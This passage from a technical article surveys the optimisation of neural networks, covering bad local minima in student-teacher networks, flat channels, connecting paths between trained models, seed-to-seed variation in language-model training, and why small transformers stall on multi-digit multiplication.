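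| Teacher's units | Student of the same size | Student with one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

With two or more extra units, no run ended in a bad minimum, although the experiments covered only students with up to 20 units. A single extra unit helps less as the teacher grows, so larger teachers may require more than two extra units.

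These are true minima, unlike some of the points that the 2014 searches may have found. Safran and Shamir used exact arithmetic to check that the gradient at the end of a run was tiny and every curvature was clearly positive. Together with a bound on how fast the curvature can change, this guarantees that the loss everywhere on some small sphere around the point is higher than at the point itself, so the sphere must contain a minimum. But these minima are not very bad. With 20 units in each network, their average loss was 0.033, about 1% of the loss from always guessing the teacher's average output.

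Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, worked out the structure of these minima. In each one, some of the student's units point roughly away from the teacher unit they should copy, and the other units tilt to compensate. For example, in one of Safran and Shamir's minima with six units, five student units each match a teacher unit almost exactly but lean slightly towards the sixth teacher unit, while the sixth student unit points partly in the opposite direction. This compensation cancels the gradient that would otherwise turn the reversed unit around.

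The loss at such a minimum depends on the number of reversed units, so training runs end at a few separate loss levels with almost nothing in between. Huang and colleagues followed gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, from 10,000 random starts with a 17-unit teacher:

| Student's units | Global minimum | One reversed unit | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
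| 17 | 13.1% | 27.5% | 29.1% | 18.9% | 7.6% |
| 18 | 59.3% | 0% | 2.1% | 10.8% | 9.0% |
| 19 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0% |

Some runs ended in none of these states, so not every row adds up to 100%. The figure of 99.6% is less certain than it looks, because a comparison of training methods in the same paper gives only 77.5% for plain gradient descent with 19 units. When the output weights were also trainable, the figure was 99.5%. With a 20-unit teacher, some runs got stuck even with two extra units.

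An extra unit helps by giving gradient descent new directions to move in. Safran and co-authors proved in 2021 that splitting one of a student network's units in two can turn a bad minimum into a saddle, since the two halves can then move apart. Huang and colleagues found that one extra unit removes the minima with one reversed unit, but not those with two or more. The surviving minima exist only in the wider network, so adding an idle unit to an old minimum doesn't produce them.

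### A minimum that no width removes

Adding units does not always remove bad minima, although the student and teacher experiments suggest that a few more would always be enough. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) constructed a counterexample in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*. Their teacher has two inputs and three ReLUs, whose weight vectors have length 1 and point at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. Every student with three or more units has a bad minimum for this teacher.

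They first proved that a three-unit student has a bad minimum. To get one for a wider student, they split one of the three units into several copies that point in the same direction and divided its output weight among them, which leaves the output unchanged. In this case, turning the copies away from each other raises the loss, so the wider student is at a minimum too. They also considered critical points of two-input networks where all the output weights are positive, and proved that the student's units there point in at most twice as many directions as the teacher has units. At such points, most units of a very wide student are copies of each other.

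A small change to the design can remove these minima. The ReLU is the sum of two simpler functions:

max(0, z) = ½|z| + ½z

The output of a ReLU network is therefore a sum of absolute values plus a linear function of the input. The same weights determine both parts, so a change that improves one can make the other worse. Zimmermann and colleagues add a skip connection with its own trainable weights, which adds another linear function of the input to the output. This function can correct any error in the linear part, so the hidden units only have to fit the sum of absolute values.

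They proved that with this connection, any student at least as wide as its teacher has no bad minimum with non-negative output weights, provided the teacher's output weights are positive and its weight vectors lie in a single plane. They found the proofs with substantial help from generative AI and checked them in Lean.

Residual connections in deep networks are similar, though they bypass one layer or block at a time. The theorem supports the idea that such connections make training easier partly by removing bad minima, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave the question open for deeper ones. They also do not give the share of random starts that lead to the persistent minimum, which could be very small for wide student networks, as it is in the example with |x|.

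### Flat channels to infinity

The loss may still be falling in a training run that seems to have settled in a minimum. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) describes channels in which the loss falls more and more slowly while some weights grow without limit.

In the simplest case, a channel involves two hidden units. Their incoming weights become more and more alike, while one output weight grows towards plus infinity and the other towards minus infinity. The large contributions almost cancel out, and what remains is a difference quotient:

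[σ(z + ε) − σ(z − ε)] / 2ε

Here σ is the activation function and ε measures how far apart the two units still are. As ε shrinks, this approaches the derivative σ′(z). In a network with several inputs, the pair of units ends up computing a gated linear unit, which is σ′ multiplied by a linear function of the input. A single ordinary hidden unit cannot compute this product. The loss keeps falling because the approximation keeps improving.

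The improvement along the channel soon becomes tiny because the slope shrinks with the cube of ε. Doubling the output weights makes the slope eight times smaller. With gradient flow, training must run about four times as long to halve the remaining gap. SGD and Adam get stuck near the entrance, at a point that looks like a flat minimum, because the curvature across the channel grows as 1/ε² until their steps overshoot.

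Martinelli and colleagues trained small networks with smooth activation functions on several regression tasks. On every task, a substantial share of random starts led into channels, with a larger share for rougher target functions. In networks with three hidden layers, channels appeared in every layer. Ending up in a channel is not necessarily bad, since the final losses were similar to those at ordinary minima, and in one small example the end of a channel was the global minimum. The researchers expect channels in large models too but have not yet measured how common they are there.

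The channels run alongside lines of critical points. As in the splitting argument above, copying a unit can turn a critical point of a smaller network into such a line in a larger one. Martinelli and colleagues found that 10% to 30% of runs in small networks without biases ended on one of these lines, with the same loss as a smaller network. Adding biases made this very rare.

### More tokens than parameters

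Most of these theorems do not cover language models. The wide-network proofs assume that the network has more parameters than training examples and can fit every example exactly. A language model makes a prediction at every token, so each token is in effect an example. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, and the ratio of tokens to parameters has since risen steeply for many models. In 2024 Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

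More parameters would not make an exact fit possible, because the same words can have different continuations. If "tomorrow it will be" is followed by "sunny" half the time and "rainy" the other half, the best prediction is 50% for each, and the loss on that word is still ln 2, or about 0.69. The lowest possible loss on ordinary text is therefore well above zero. Many of the positive results assume that an exact fit is possible, so they don't apply to ordinary text. These include the guarantees for the single neuron with exponentially many minima and for the tree tensor networks of Furman and colleagues.

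Fine-tuning is a partial exception. A company might fine-tune a model with billions of parameters on only a few thousand examples, which changes the weights little. Malladi and co-authors found in 2022 that the tangent kernel often describes this training fairly well. But fine-tuning starts from a trained network, so their result does not explain how the original training succeeded.

The student and teacher setting is closer to the original training because the student trains on fresh examples. Huang and colleagues show that their results also hold for SGD on fresh examples if the learning rate is small enough. But the benefit of extra width in their experiments depends on the student having more units than the teacher, and nobody knows how many units a network would need to predict text as well as possible. Larger language models keep reaching lower losses, which suggests that the smaller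 ones had no more units than they needed, but could also mean that larger models are easier to train. We cannot distinguish these explanations from loss figures alone.

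## Whether separate training runs end equally well

Most of the theorems do not cover large language models, but experiments can. If a network often falls into bad minima, training it several times from different random starts should produce some runs with higher final losses than others. The two-unit ReLU network trained to output 1 for both x = 1 and x = −1 ends at a loss of ½ in half of runs and at zero in the other half. For the single neuron with 20 inputs, between four and eight weights end in their worse valley in most runs, so the final error varies from about 2.2 to 3.2.

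A clear gap between the results of different runs proves that the worse runs could have done better. Similar results are harder to interpret, because every run might fall short by the same amount.

### Fitting random labels

In 2017 Zhang and co-authors gave each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 a label picked at random from the ten classes, so there was no rule to learn, and trained standard networks on them with the usual settings. The networks learned all or nearly all of the random labels, and training took only a little longer than with the true ones. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a network reached about 95% accuracy on random labels.

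Neural networks can fit training images whose labels were assigned at random. Researchers mostly cite this result because it shows that a network can fit its training data without learning anything that helps with new images. It is also evidence that the loss landscape is not full of poor local minima. No pattern links the images that share a random label, so the network has to learn 50,000 labels individually, and such minima should have stopped gradient descent well before it fit them all.

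These networks had more than 20 parameters for every training image, so the result agrees with the theorems about very wide networks. It is also consistent with the failures on parity. A network can memorise random labels one image at a time, lowering the loss with each one, whereas a partly correct parity rule does no better than guessing on fresh examples.

### Paths between trained networks

In 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. studied how the loss changes along paths between the weights of two image classifiers trained from different starting weights. The loss usually rises steeply along the straight line between them, and a network halfway along may do little better than guessing. But both groups found curved paths along which the loss stays low.

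Garipov and co-authors used simple curves such as

φ(t) = (1 − t)²A + 2t(1 − t)C + t²B

where A and B are the weights of the two trained networks and t runs from 0 to 1. A third set of weights, C, bends the curve. Each step of the search picks a random t, computes the loss of the network at that point on the curve, and adjusts C to lower it. Draxler and co-authors adapted a method that chemists use to find the easiest route between two arrangements of a molecule. It links the endpoints by a chain of intermediate networks and moves each of them downhill, at right angles to the path. On CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, accuracy was nearly constant along the paths, on training and test images alike.

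The two-parameter network shows how extra units make such paths possible. Any route from its minimum at (1, 1) to the one at (−1, −1) passes through a point where the loss is ½. With a second hidden unit, the output becomes (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x. The first unit's weights can then shrink from 1 to 0 while a₂b₂ rises from 0 to 1, and continue to −1 while a₂b₂ falls back to 0. The loss stays at zero along this path because the sum a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ stays at 1. It still reaches ½ on the straight line between the same endpoints.

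So separately trained classifiers don't sit in isolated minima, and which solution a run finds makes little difference to the loss. But both ends of each path came from successful runs, so the paths don't show that a run stuck at a high loss would have a way out, or that no other region has a lower loss.

### Reordering the hidden units

Part of the loss barrier on the straight line between two trained networks exists only because they order their hidden units differently. For example, two networks might each add two ReLUs, with input weights (1, −1) in one and (−1, 1) in the other. Both output |x|, but a network with the average of their weights, (0, 0), outputs zero everywhere. Swapping the units in one of the original networks makes the two identical. A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, a number with more than 1,100 digits, and they all compute the same function.

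Entezari and co-authors conjectured in 2021 that if two networks trained by SGD are wide enough, the units of one can be reordered so that the straight line between the two solutions has no loss barrier. Ainsworth and co-authors tested this in 2022 by pairing the units with the most similar weights across the two networks, one layer at a time, and repeating until the pairings stopped changing. The barrier disappeared for very wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 but remained for narrower ones. Ainsworth and co-authors also constructed a small example in which no reordering removes the barrier.

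A large barrier also remained between networks trained on ImageNet. Jordan and co-authors traced much of it to averaging the networks, which makes the outputs of hidden units vary too little. Rescaling those outputs removed about three-quarters of the barrier. Transformers have symmetries besides the order of their units. Theus and co-authors reported in 2025 that they had used these to find straight paths with little or no barrier between separately trained vision transformers and between separately trained GPT-2 models.

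A remaining barrier between two equally good networks is a problem for averaging their weights, but it doesn't mean that either network is in a bad minimum.

### Bad minima from unusual starts

These landscapes do contain bad minima, and Goldblum and co-authors found some in 2020. One of their constructions builds the best linear classifier for the data into a ReLU network with biases so large that every unit stays on. As with the three examples of |x|, no small change to the weights turns a unit off, so none can beat the linear classifier, although the network could fit the data much better. They also began ordinary training from extreme initial values, and some of these runs stalled at losses that runs with standard initial weights easily get below.

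The loss landscape is the same whatever the initial weights, so the good results of ordinary training depend on where it begins. Standard initial weights leave each ReLU on for some inputs and off for others, far from minima where every ReLU is on for all inputs or every one is off for all inputs.

### The spread between language models

Language models are a harder test because they can't fit their training data exactly. Researchers repeat a run with a different seed, a number that determines the random initial weights and usually the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is a public collection of ten such runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with each run covering about 300 billion tokens. Benchmark accuracy and internal representations developed similarly across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, both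 at the largest size.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.008 in the loss across five runs of a 300-million-parameter language model on a small dataset. A difference of that size means that one model gives the correct next token about 0.8% more probability, on average, than another.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation in loss between 0.0002 and 0.003 over three separately sampled training sets. Changing the batch size, learning rate and number of passes through the data together changed the loss by up to 0.06, at least 20 times the standard deviation. Benchmark scores can be similarly stable. Three runs in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5.

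In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, runs that differed only in data order had a standard deviation of 0.0072, nearly as large as that of runs that also differed in initial weights. If the initial weights determined whether a run ended in a better or worse basin, runs that shared them should have agreed more closely. Five runs are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely, but the spread looks more like general sensitivity to small disturbances than an effect of the starting point.

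The loss is also predictable throughout training. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) compares models of different sizes, each trained on the amount of data that makes best use of its computing power. When compute and loss are rescaled to equal 1 at the end of training, the loss curves coincide. If the learning rate falls towards the end, the curves for different sizes differ by less than the random variation between seeds. If some models got stuck in local minima earlier than others, their curves would not match this closely.

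Separate training runs can reach the same loss and still make different predictions. When this happens with language models, neither model has reached the lowest possible loss on text, because only predicting the true probabilities of each next token achieves it. Averaging the two models' predictions would give a lower loss than either model alone.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured this disagreement in the PolyPythias runs. The runs' predictions became more alike while the models learned how common each word is, then diverged sharply as the models began to use context, even though the loss fell throughout. After about 2,000 steps the larger models slowly grew more alike again, while the smallest hardly did. The disagreement remaining at the end shows that the models fall short of perfect prediction,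 but the cause could be their size, the limited data or the optimisation.

### Runs that fail

Some training runs end much worse than others. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained eight models with the GPT-2 small architecture that differed only in their initial weights and data order. Five ended with a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, so their losses were about 0.13, 0.25 and 0.73 higher than the best run's. The same architecture did well in the other five runs, so limited capacity doesn't explain the worse results.

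A bad minimum could explain these failures, but so could unstable training. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) describes four runs that differed only in their seed, two of which diverged. A run counted as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous lowest value for at least 600 steps. Without the noise that the experimenters had added to the data, none of 20 seeds diverged at any model size. A diverged run had already reached a lower loss than the one it ended with, so no barrier kept it from getting there, and its own training steps raised the loss again.

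Engineers can often rescue such a run. When Google trained its 540-billion-parameter model PaLM in 2022, the loss spiked about 20 times. Each time, the team restarted from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped a few hundred batches of data, and the spike didn't recur. The skipped batches caused no spikes when the team used them at another point in training, so the spikes came from the combination of particular data and a particular state of the network.

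The two PolyPythias outliers also had loss spikes, and their weight statistics diverged from those of the other runs long before their scores fell. The evidence on Oskin's three failures is less clear. His batches held about 33,000 tokens, compared with two million in PolyPythias, and the resulting noisier gradients may have contributed. The early layers of the failed models used less than half as many independent directions as those of the successful ones. Continuing the failed runs with a lower learning rate, or measuring the curvature where they ended, would help distinguish instability from a bad minimum.

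A fine-tuning run can also occasionally end up worse than the others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), two of three fine-tuning runs on a 35-billion-parameter model scored about 76 on the study's tests, and the third scored 68.7. That gap was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe tested in the study.

There is little evidence on whether separate training runs of large models end equally well. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that researchers rarely repeat a run with several seeds at this scale, and cites two comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that used a single run per method. Its own experiments used three seeds on models with up to 3.1 billion parameters, and one variant diverged in one of its three runs. Repeating a full training run of the largest models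 would be too expensive. If developers restart or abandon runs that go badly, the published results will also make training look more consistent than it is.

### The river valley

Successful runs may end with such similar losses because none has reached a minimum. Wen and co-authors suggested in 2024 that a language model's loss landscape resembles a river valley, with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently downwards. During training, the weights bounce from side to side while moving slowly downstream.

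A valley with two parameters is enough to work this out. Let x be the distance from the river and y the distance downstream, and let the loss be

L(x, y) = ½λx² − sy

Here λ is the curvature of the sides and s is the slope of the river. If the gradient in the x direction has random noise with variance σ², SGD settles into bouncing at an average height above the river of

ησ² / (2(2 − ηλ))

and each step moves it downstream far enough to lower the loss by ηs². For λ = 10, σ = 1 and s = 0.05, this gives:

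| Learning rate η | Average height above the river | Drop along the river in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.025 |

The larger learning rate makes ten times as much progress along the valley, but the loss doesn't fully reflect this because the network stays higher up the valley's sides. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at the end removes nearly all of the extra loss within about 20 steps without undoing the progress along the valley.

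This accounts for the quick drop in loss at the end of a common training schedule, which keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and then lowers it. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, lowered the learning rate over the last 20% of the tokens. The loss generally fell further in runs with larger learning rates and smaller batches, as one would expect if the network had been bouncing higher in those runs.

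If the river-valley picture of the loss landscape is right, language model training usually stops because the computing budget runs out, while the loss could still fall further along the valley. Runs with the same settings have by then moved about the same distance along the valley, so they reach similar losses whether or not there is a bad minimum further on.

### From sharp to flat regions

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models with 93 million and 170 million parameters and tracked the sharpness, a measure of curvature equal to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The sharpness was very high just after the first step and then fell quickly, so training moved from a sharp region to a flatter one. They saw the same change in models with up to 530 million parameters.

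Training becomes unstable once the learning rate η exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness, and the guaranteed improvement per step shrinks to zero as η approaches that limit. Developers therefore raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training, which is called a warm-up. When Zhou and colleagues cut the warm-up to 16 steps, the loss plateaued temporarily around the end of it at every learning rate they tried, and larger rates also caused higher spikes. A longer warm-up made spikes less likely. The plateaus occurred because the steps were too large for the region, even though there was still a direction that would lower the loss.

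Later in training, the batch size mattered more. After 20,480 steps, models trained with batches of 7.8 million tokens had a lower loss than models trained with 0.49 million, but the loss around them rose faster when the researchers shifted the weights in a random direction. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between deep and wide basins. In their theory, the probability of ending in basin i is proportional to exp(−Fᵢ/τ), where

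Fᵢ = Lᵢ + (τ/2) ln det Hᵢ

Lᵢ is the loss at the bottom of basin i, and ln det Hᵢ is the sum of the logarithms of the basin's curvatures, which is smaller for wide basins. The noise level τ is proportional to the learning rate η divided by the batch size. Suppose one basin has a loss 0.01 lower than another but is narrower, with ln det H larger by 1,000. Training is then more likely to end in the deeper basin if τ is below 0.00002, and in the wider one if τ is above that.

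The theorem assumes the landscape has separate minima with positive curvature in every direction, but the Hessians of real networks have many eigenvalues at or near zero. It also describes a process that has run long enough to move between basins many times, which could take far longer than any training run. The experimental results can be explained without separate basins, because a plot along one random direction can't show whether two models are in different basins or in different parts of the same valley.

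One experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests a single valley. They increased the batch size at different points in training, and all the loss curves eventually joined the same trajectory, however long the runs had trained with small batches. They say their theory can't fully explain this. In the simple valley described above, the curves would join this way because the height above the river depends on the current batch size, while the progress downstream depends only on the number of steps. If small batches had led some runs permanently into a different basin, those runs should have stayed on a different curve.

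### Basins of capability

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) also describe basins in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, but in a different sense. They added random changes to all the weights of models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured benchmark scores for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. The scores stayed the same until the changes reached a certain size, then collapsed. Larger models tolerated larger changes. For one model, they established with 99% confidence that changes of a given size leave the safety score unchanged in more than 90% of directions.

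These flat floors arise partly because benchmarks score each answer as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues used measures based on the probabilities the models assign, the landscape was smooth and had no flat floors.

They also searched for the worst direction and found that a small move along it destroyed every ability they measured. High dimension makes both results possible. Near a minimum, a small random change with standard deviation σ in each of N weights raises the loss on average by ½σ² times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. A change of the same length in the steepest direction raises it by ½σ²N times the largest eigenvalue. If a few directions are steep and billions are nearly flat, the second increase is much larger.

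A bowl-shaped plot of the loss along random directions is poor evidence that a network is at a minimum. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a random direction typically has only about 0.001% of its length along the gradient, so the plot would look much the same even if another direction clearly lowered the loss.

### Better optimisers

If training is only slow, a worse optimiser will reach the same loss as a better one after more steps, but if training gets stuck, it might never reach that loss.

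Plain SGD performs much worse than Adam on language models, but this does not necessarily mean that it is stuck in a local minimum. Kunstner and co-authors found in 2024 that SGD makes especially slow progress on rare words, because each one contributes little to the average gradient. Adam largely avoids this problem by rescaling the step for each parameter. Both methods minimize the same loss function, so the lower-loss parameter settings that Adam reaches also exist for SGD.

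Differences among modern optimisers are much smaller. In 2025 Wen, Hall, Ma and Liang carefully tuned the settings of about ten methods before comparing them. The best ones, such as Muon, rescale whole tables of weights together. AdamW, the standard version of Adam, reached the same loss as these methods, so it wasn't stuck at a higher one in this study. It took about 1.4 times as long in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as long at 1.2 billion.

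Faster training still lowers the loss if the budget is fixed. According to a formula that DeepMind fitted to its own training runs in 2022, increasing the data for a 1.2-billion-parameter model by 10%, from 20 tokens per parameter to 22, would lower its loss by about 0.01. That is at least three times the standard deviation in loss between runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Further refinements may help even less. Some recent methods keep the weights at a fixed length during training, and *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* examines whether also keeping groups of weights at right angles helps. For the version tested at all three model sizes, the results rule out an improvement larger than 0.005 at 360 million parameters, or 0.003 at 1.3 and 3.1 billion.

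Changing the training schedule can save more. Zhou and colleagues started with small batches and increased the batch size late in training. Their run nearly matched the final loss of one that used large batches throughout, and it needed only about a quarter as many tokens.

None of these comparisons rules out a region with much lower loss. All the methods start from similar random weights and follow local slopes, so they could all miss the same region.

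### Rising scores and regions that no run reaches

Language models continue to improve. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. The best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, slightly more than Epoch's figure of 14 points a year since September 2024. If local minima had already stopped AI systems from learning more, the scores should have levelled off.

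However, the index can't isolate the effect of local minima, because developers can change a model's size, data, training methods and the computing it uses to answer questions all at once, and they publish few details. Scores could rise even if every run ended in a bad minimum. For example, if training always stopped 5% above the lowest loss a network could reach, a larger network would still end with a lower loss than a smaller one whenever its lowest possible loss was lower.

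Runs can also agree closely when all of them end with a high error. If the neuron with 20 inputs is extended to two million inputs, each with its own pair of examples, about 600,000 weights end in their worse valley in every run, and the random differences between runs nearly average out. The final errors have a standard deviation of only about 0.06% of their mean, yet each is about twice the lowest possible error. In this example, runs of a larger network agree more closely, but their results are still bad.

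Unlike this neuron, language models have weights that interact, and nobody has found evidence of such a large shortfall in them. But transformers can miss much better settings on particular tasks. Small transformers that used no chain of intermediate steps, for example, missed them on parity until training gave them a target at every position. Comparing the final losses of the runs without those targets would have shown close agreement and no sign that better settings existed.

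## When a transformer stops improving: multi-digit multiplication

Small transformers stall on multiplication as well as on parity. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and compared the internals of a network that failed with those of one that succeeded. They concluded that the failed networks were stuck in a "local optimum". Their experiments show that the network was capable of a far lower loss, but not that it was in a local minimum.

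### The same network at 1% and at 100%

The network has two layers with four attention heads each. Bai and colleagues trained it from random weights on 80,800 products, with all numbers written backwards, units first. It had to give the eight digits of the answer straight after the question. Progress stopped after 13 passes through the data, with about 1% of answers fully correct and about 81% of digits right. The share of correct digits was the same after 60 passes. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

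Bai and colleagues then trained the small network with a method called implicit chain of thought. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. For 12 × 34, the chain gives 48 (12 × 4), then 360 (12 × 30), then the running sum, 408. At first, every training example included the whole chain. After each pass, they deleted another eight tokens from the start of the chain, until only the question and the answer remained. After 13 passes, the network got 100% of new problems right without writing any steps.

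So two layers are enough for four-digit multiplication. The failed network did as badly on its training examples as on new ones, so training had failed to find a solution rather than found one that didn't generalize. The last stage of the successful training used the same kind of examples and the same loss as the failed run. Gradient descent reached a low point of this loss from the weights that the earlier stages had produced, but did not reach one from random weights in the time it had.

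In the successful network, first-layer attention heads each pick out a pair of digits and store information about their product at some position in the text. Second-layer heads then collect the stored products that the next digit needs. When Bai and colleagues changed a single digit of the question, the successful network's predictions shifted for the answer digits that depend on it. The failed network's predictions for the middle digits missed many of these dependencies.

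### Why the middle digits are hard

A product of two three-digit numbers is enough to show the difficulty. For 478 × 396, long multiplication by columns goes like this:

| Place | Products in the column | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8×6 = 48 | 0 | 48 | 8 | 4 |
| Tens | 7×6 + 8×9 = 114 | 4 | 118 | 8 | 11 |
| Hundreds | 4×6 + 7×9 + 8×3 = 111 | 11 | 122 | 2 | 12 |
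| Thousands | 4×9 + 7×3 = 57 | 12 | 69 | 9 | 6 |
| Ten thousands | 4×3 = 12 | 6 | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| Hundred thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 189,288. Its units digit depends on one product of two digits, but its hundreds digit depends on six of the nine products, three directly and three through the carry. With four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on ten of the 16 products. The carry into the thousands column can be as large as 26, and the digit is wrong if that carry is off by one.

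In principle the leading digit depends on every product, but a rough estimate is usually enough to find it. For example, 480 × 400 = 192,000 gives the 1. A rough estimate isn't precise enough to give the middle digits, and calculating them from the right takes many steps.

Bai and colleagues found that the failed network learned the digits in a matching order. The loss on the units, the tens and the leading digit fell to nearly zero almost at once. The loss on the hundreds digit fell later. The network never learned the four digits between the hundreds and the leading digit. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers multiplying a 50-digit number by a single digit similarly learn from both ends at once, in line with how much information the inputs carry about each digit.

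Calculating a middle digit partly correctly improves accuracy only a little. Suppose a network is finding the thousands digit of the product of two four-digit numbers, and each digit of those numbers is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. If the network has the right carry but leaves out one of the column's four products, it gets the digit right only when the missing product ends in 0, which happens 27% of the time. If it leaves out two products, it is right 14.5% of the time, compared with 10% for pure guessing. These gains are larger than in parity, where a partly correct rule does no better than guessing, but accuracy still rises little until the method is nearly correct.

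### Testing the phrase "local optimum"

Bai and colleagues base the phrase on the loss curves of the middle digits, which go flat. They report each digit's loss and gradient size during training, but not the Hessian or any other measure of curvature, so a saddle or a long plateau would fit their results as well as a minimum.

The middle digits still produced gradients after their losses had stopped falling. The network could nevertheless have been at a critical point, because gradients from different digits and examples can cancel out when training adds them up.

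The run was also too short to show whether the model would eventually improve. It made 60 passes through 80,800 examples, for a total of about 4.8 million example presentations, and plateaus on parity can last longer than any practical run. The University of Chicago news article *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* goes beyond what the experiments show when it describes the model as stuck "no matter how long it trains".

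Later experiments on the same task give some idea of how long a stall can last. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on a million products. In their successful runs, the network learned the outermost digits first and worked inwards, so the middle digits would have looked stuck to anyone who stopped training early. In their failed run, which may have been a very long plateau, the network had still not learned the middle digits after 200,000 steps, or 25.6 million examples counting repeats.

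Measuring the curvature at the stalled weights would help show whether the transformer is at a local minimum. So would continuing training from those weights with a different optimiser, as Dauphin and colleagues did with their stalled networks. If neither revealed a way to reduce the loss, the question would stay open.

Size may also matter more than the results from the two networks suggest. Bai and colleagues write that scaling does not help, but they also cite a 2023 result by Yang and co-authors in which a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters levelled off at 95%. They present this as another plateau, though it is far above 1%. The larger model had already been trained on other data before fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Still, the result makes it hard to treat the failure of two small networks as a general limit on transformers.

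### Changing the loss or the spacing

If the stalled network lacks the column totals, training can ask for them. Bai and colleagues added a second term to the loss, so that two attention heads in the second layer also had to predict the total in each column (48, 118, 122 and so on in the example above):

L = L_answer + λ · average of (predicted total − true total)²

λ sets the weight of the second term. The two-layer network then got 99% of products right without training on any written chain of steps. It again learned the outer digits first and the hundred-thousands digit last.

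The new term may have worked because it rewards partial progress evenly. Suppose the network replaces each product it hasn't learned with the average product, 20.25. If all digits are equally likely, each missing product adds about 402 to the expected squared error, no matter how many others are missing. By contrast, the loss on the digit itself barely falls as the network learns the first few products, then falls sharply when it learns the last one.

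Satariyan and colleagues raised accuracy from 1% to 89% by putting a space between the digits, without supplying any intermediate result. A transformer predicts each token from the position before it. Without spaces, that position holds the previous digit, so the network has to represent one digit and work out the next in the same place. Adding a space lets it work out the next digit at a position that doesn't hold another digit.

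To test whether the network used the carry, Satariyan and colleagues replaced the internal values at the space before the thousands digit with those from another example that had the same column sum but a different carry. The thousands digit changed to fit the other example's carry in up to 84% of cases. The trained network's remaining errors were almost always off by one, as they would be if the carry were slightly wrong.

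They tried the unspaced format only once, so its 1% is less certain than the other figures. The three runs with spaces ended at 89%, 80% and 78%. Separate runs of language models usually reach very similar losses, but the random start can evidently make a noticeable difference on a single hard task.

### A reply that blames the layout

Bai and colleagues argue that transformers fail at multiplication because they don't learn connections between digits that are far apart. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, March 2026) disputes this diagnosis, arguing that multiplication has such connections only when the digits are written in a single line. In long multiplication on paper, every step involves only neighbouring digits.

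Wei's alternative multiplies two binary numbers on a grid. The cell in row i and column j starts with the product of bit i of one number and bit j of the other. At each step, the contents of the cells move one cell diagonally towards the first column, where they add up. Each cell in that column keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next cell. After a number of steps roughly equal to the length of the numbers, the column holds the answer. For 5 × 7, this takes six steps.

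A cellular automaton is a grid whose cells all change by the same rule, each depending only on its neighbours. Wei trained a neural network with 321 parameters to act as that rule. The training examples were grids for numbers of 2 to 6 bits at random stages of the multiplication, and the target was the correct next grid. After 15 seconds of training, the automaton made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits (about 1,233 decimal digits), 683 times the longest in training.

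This is strong evidence that the distance between digits does not in itself make multiplication hard. It is weaker evidence about why the transformer stalled, because Wei changed several things at once. The grid contains every partial product from the start, training supplies the right answer for every step, and the automaton can take thousands of steps, while the transformer has only two layers. Wei tested only binary numbers, though decimal numbers should need only a more complex rule.

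Transformers also failed on Wei's grid, though their training didn't get stuck. They learned to predict the next grid with 100% accuracy but made errors when they had to apply their own predictions repeatedly on larger grids. Wei attributes this to attention spreading over the whole grid, which makes it change with the grid's size.

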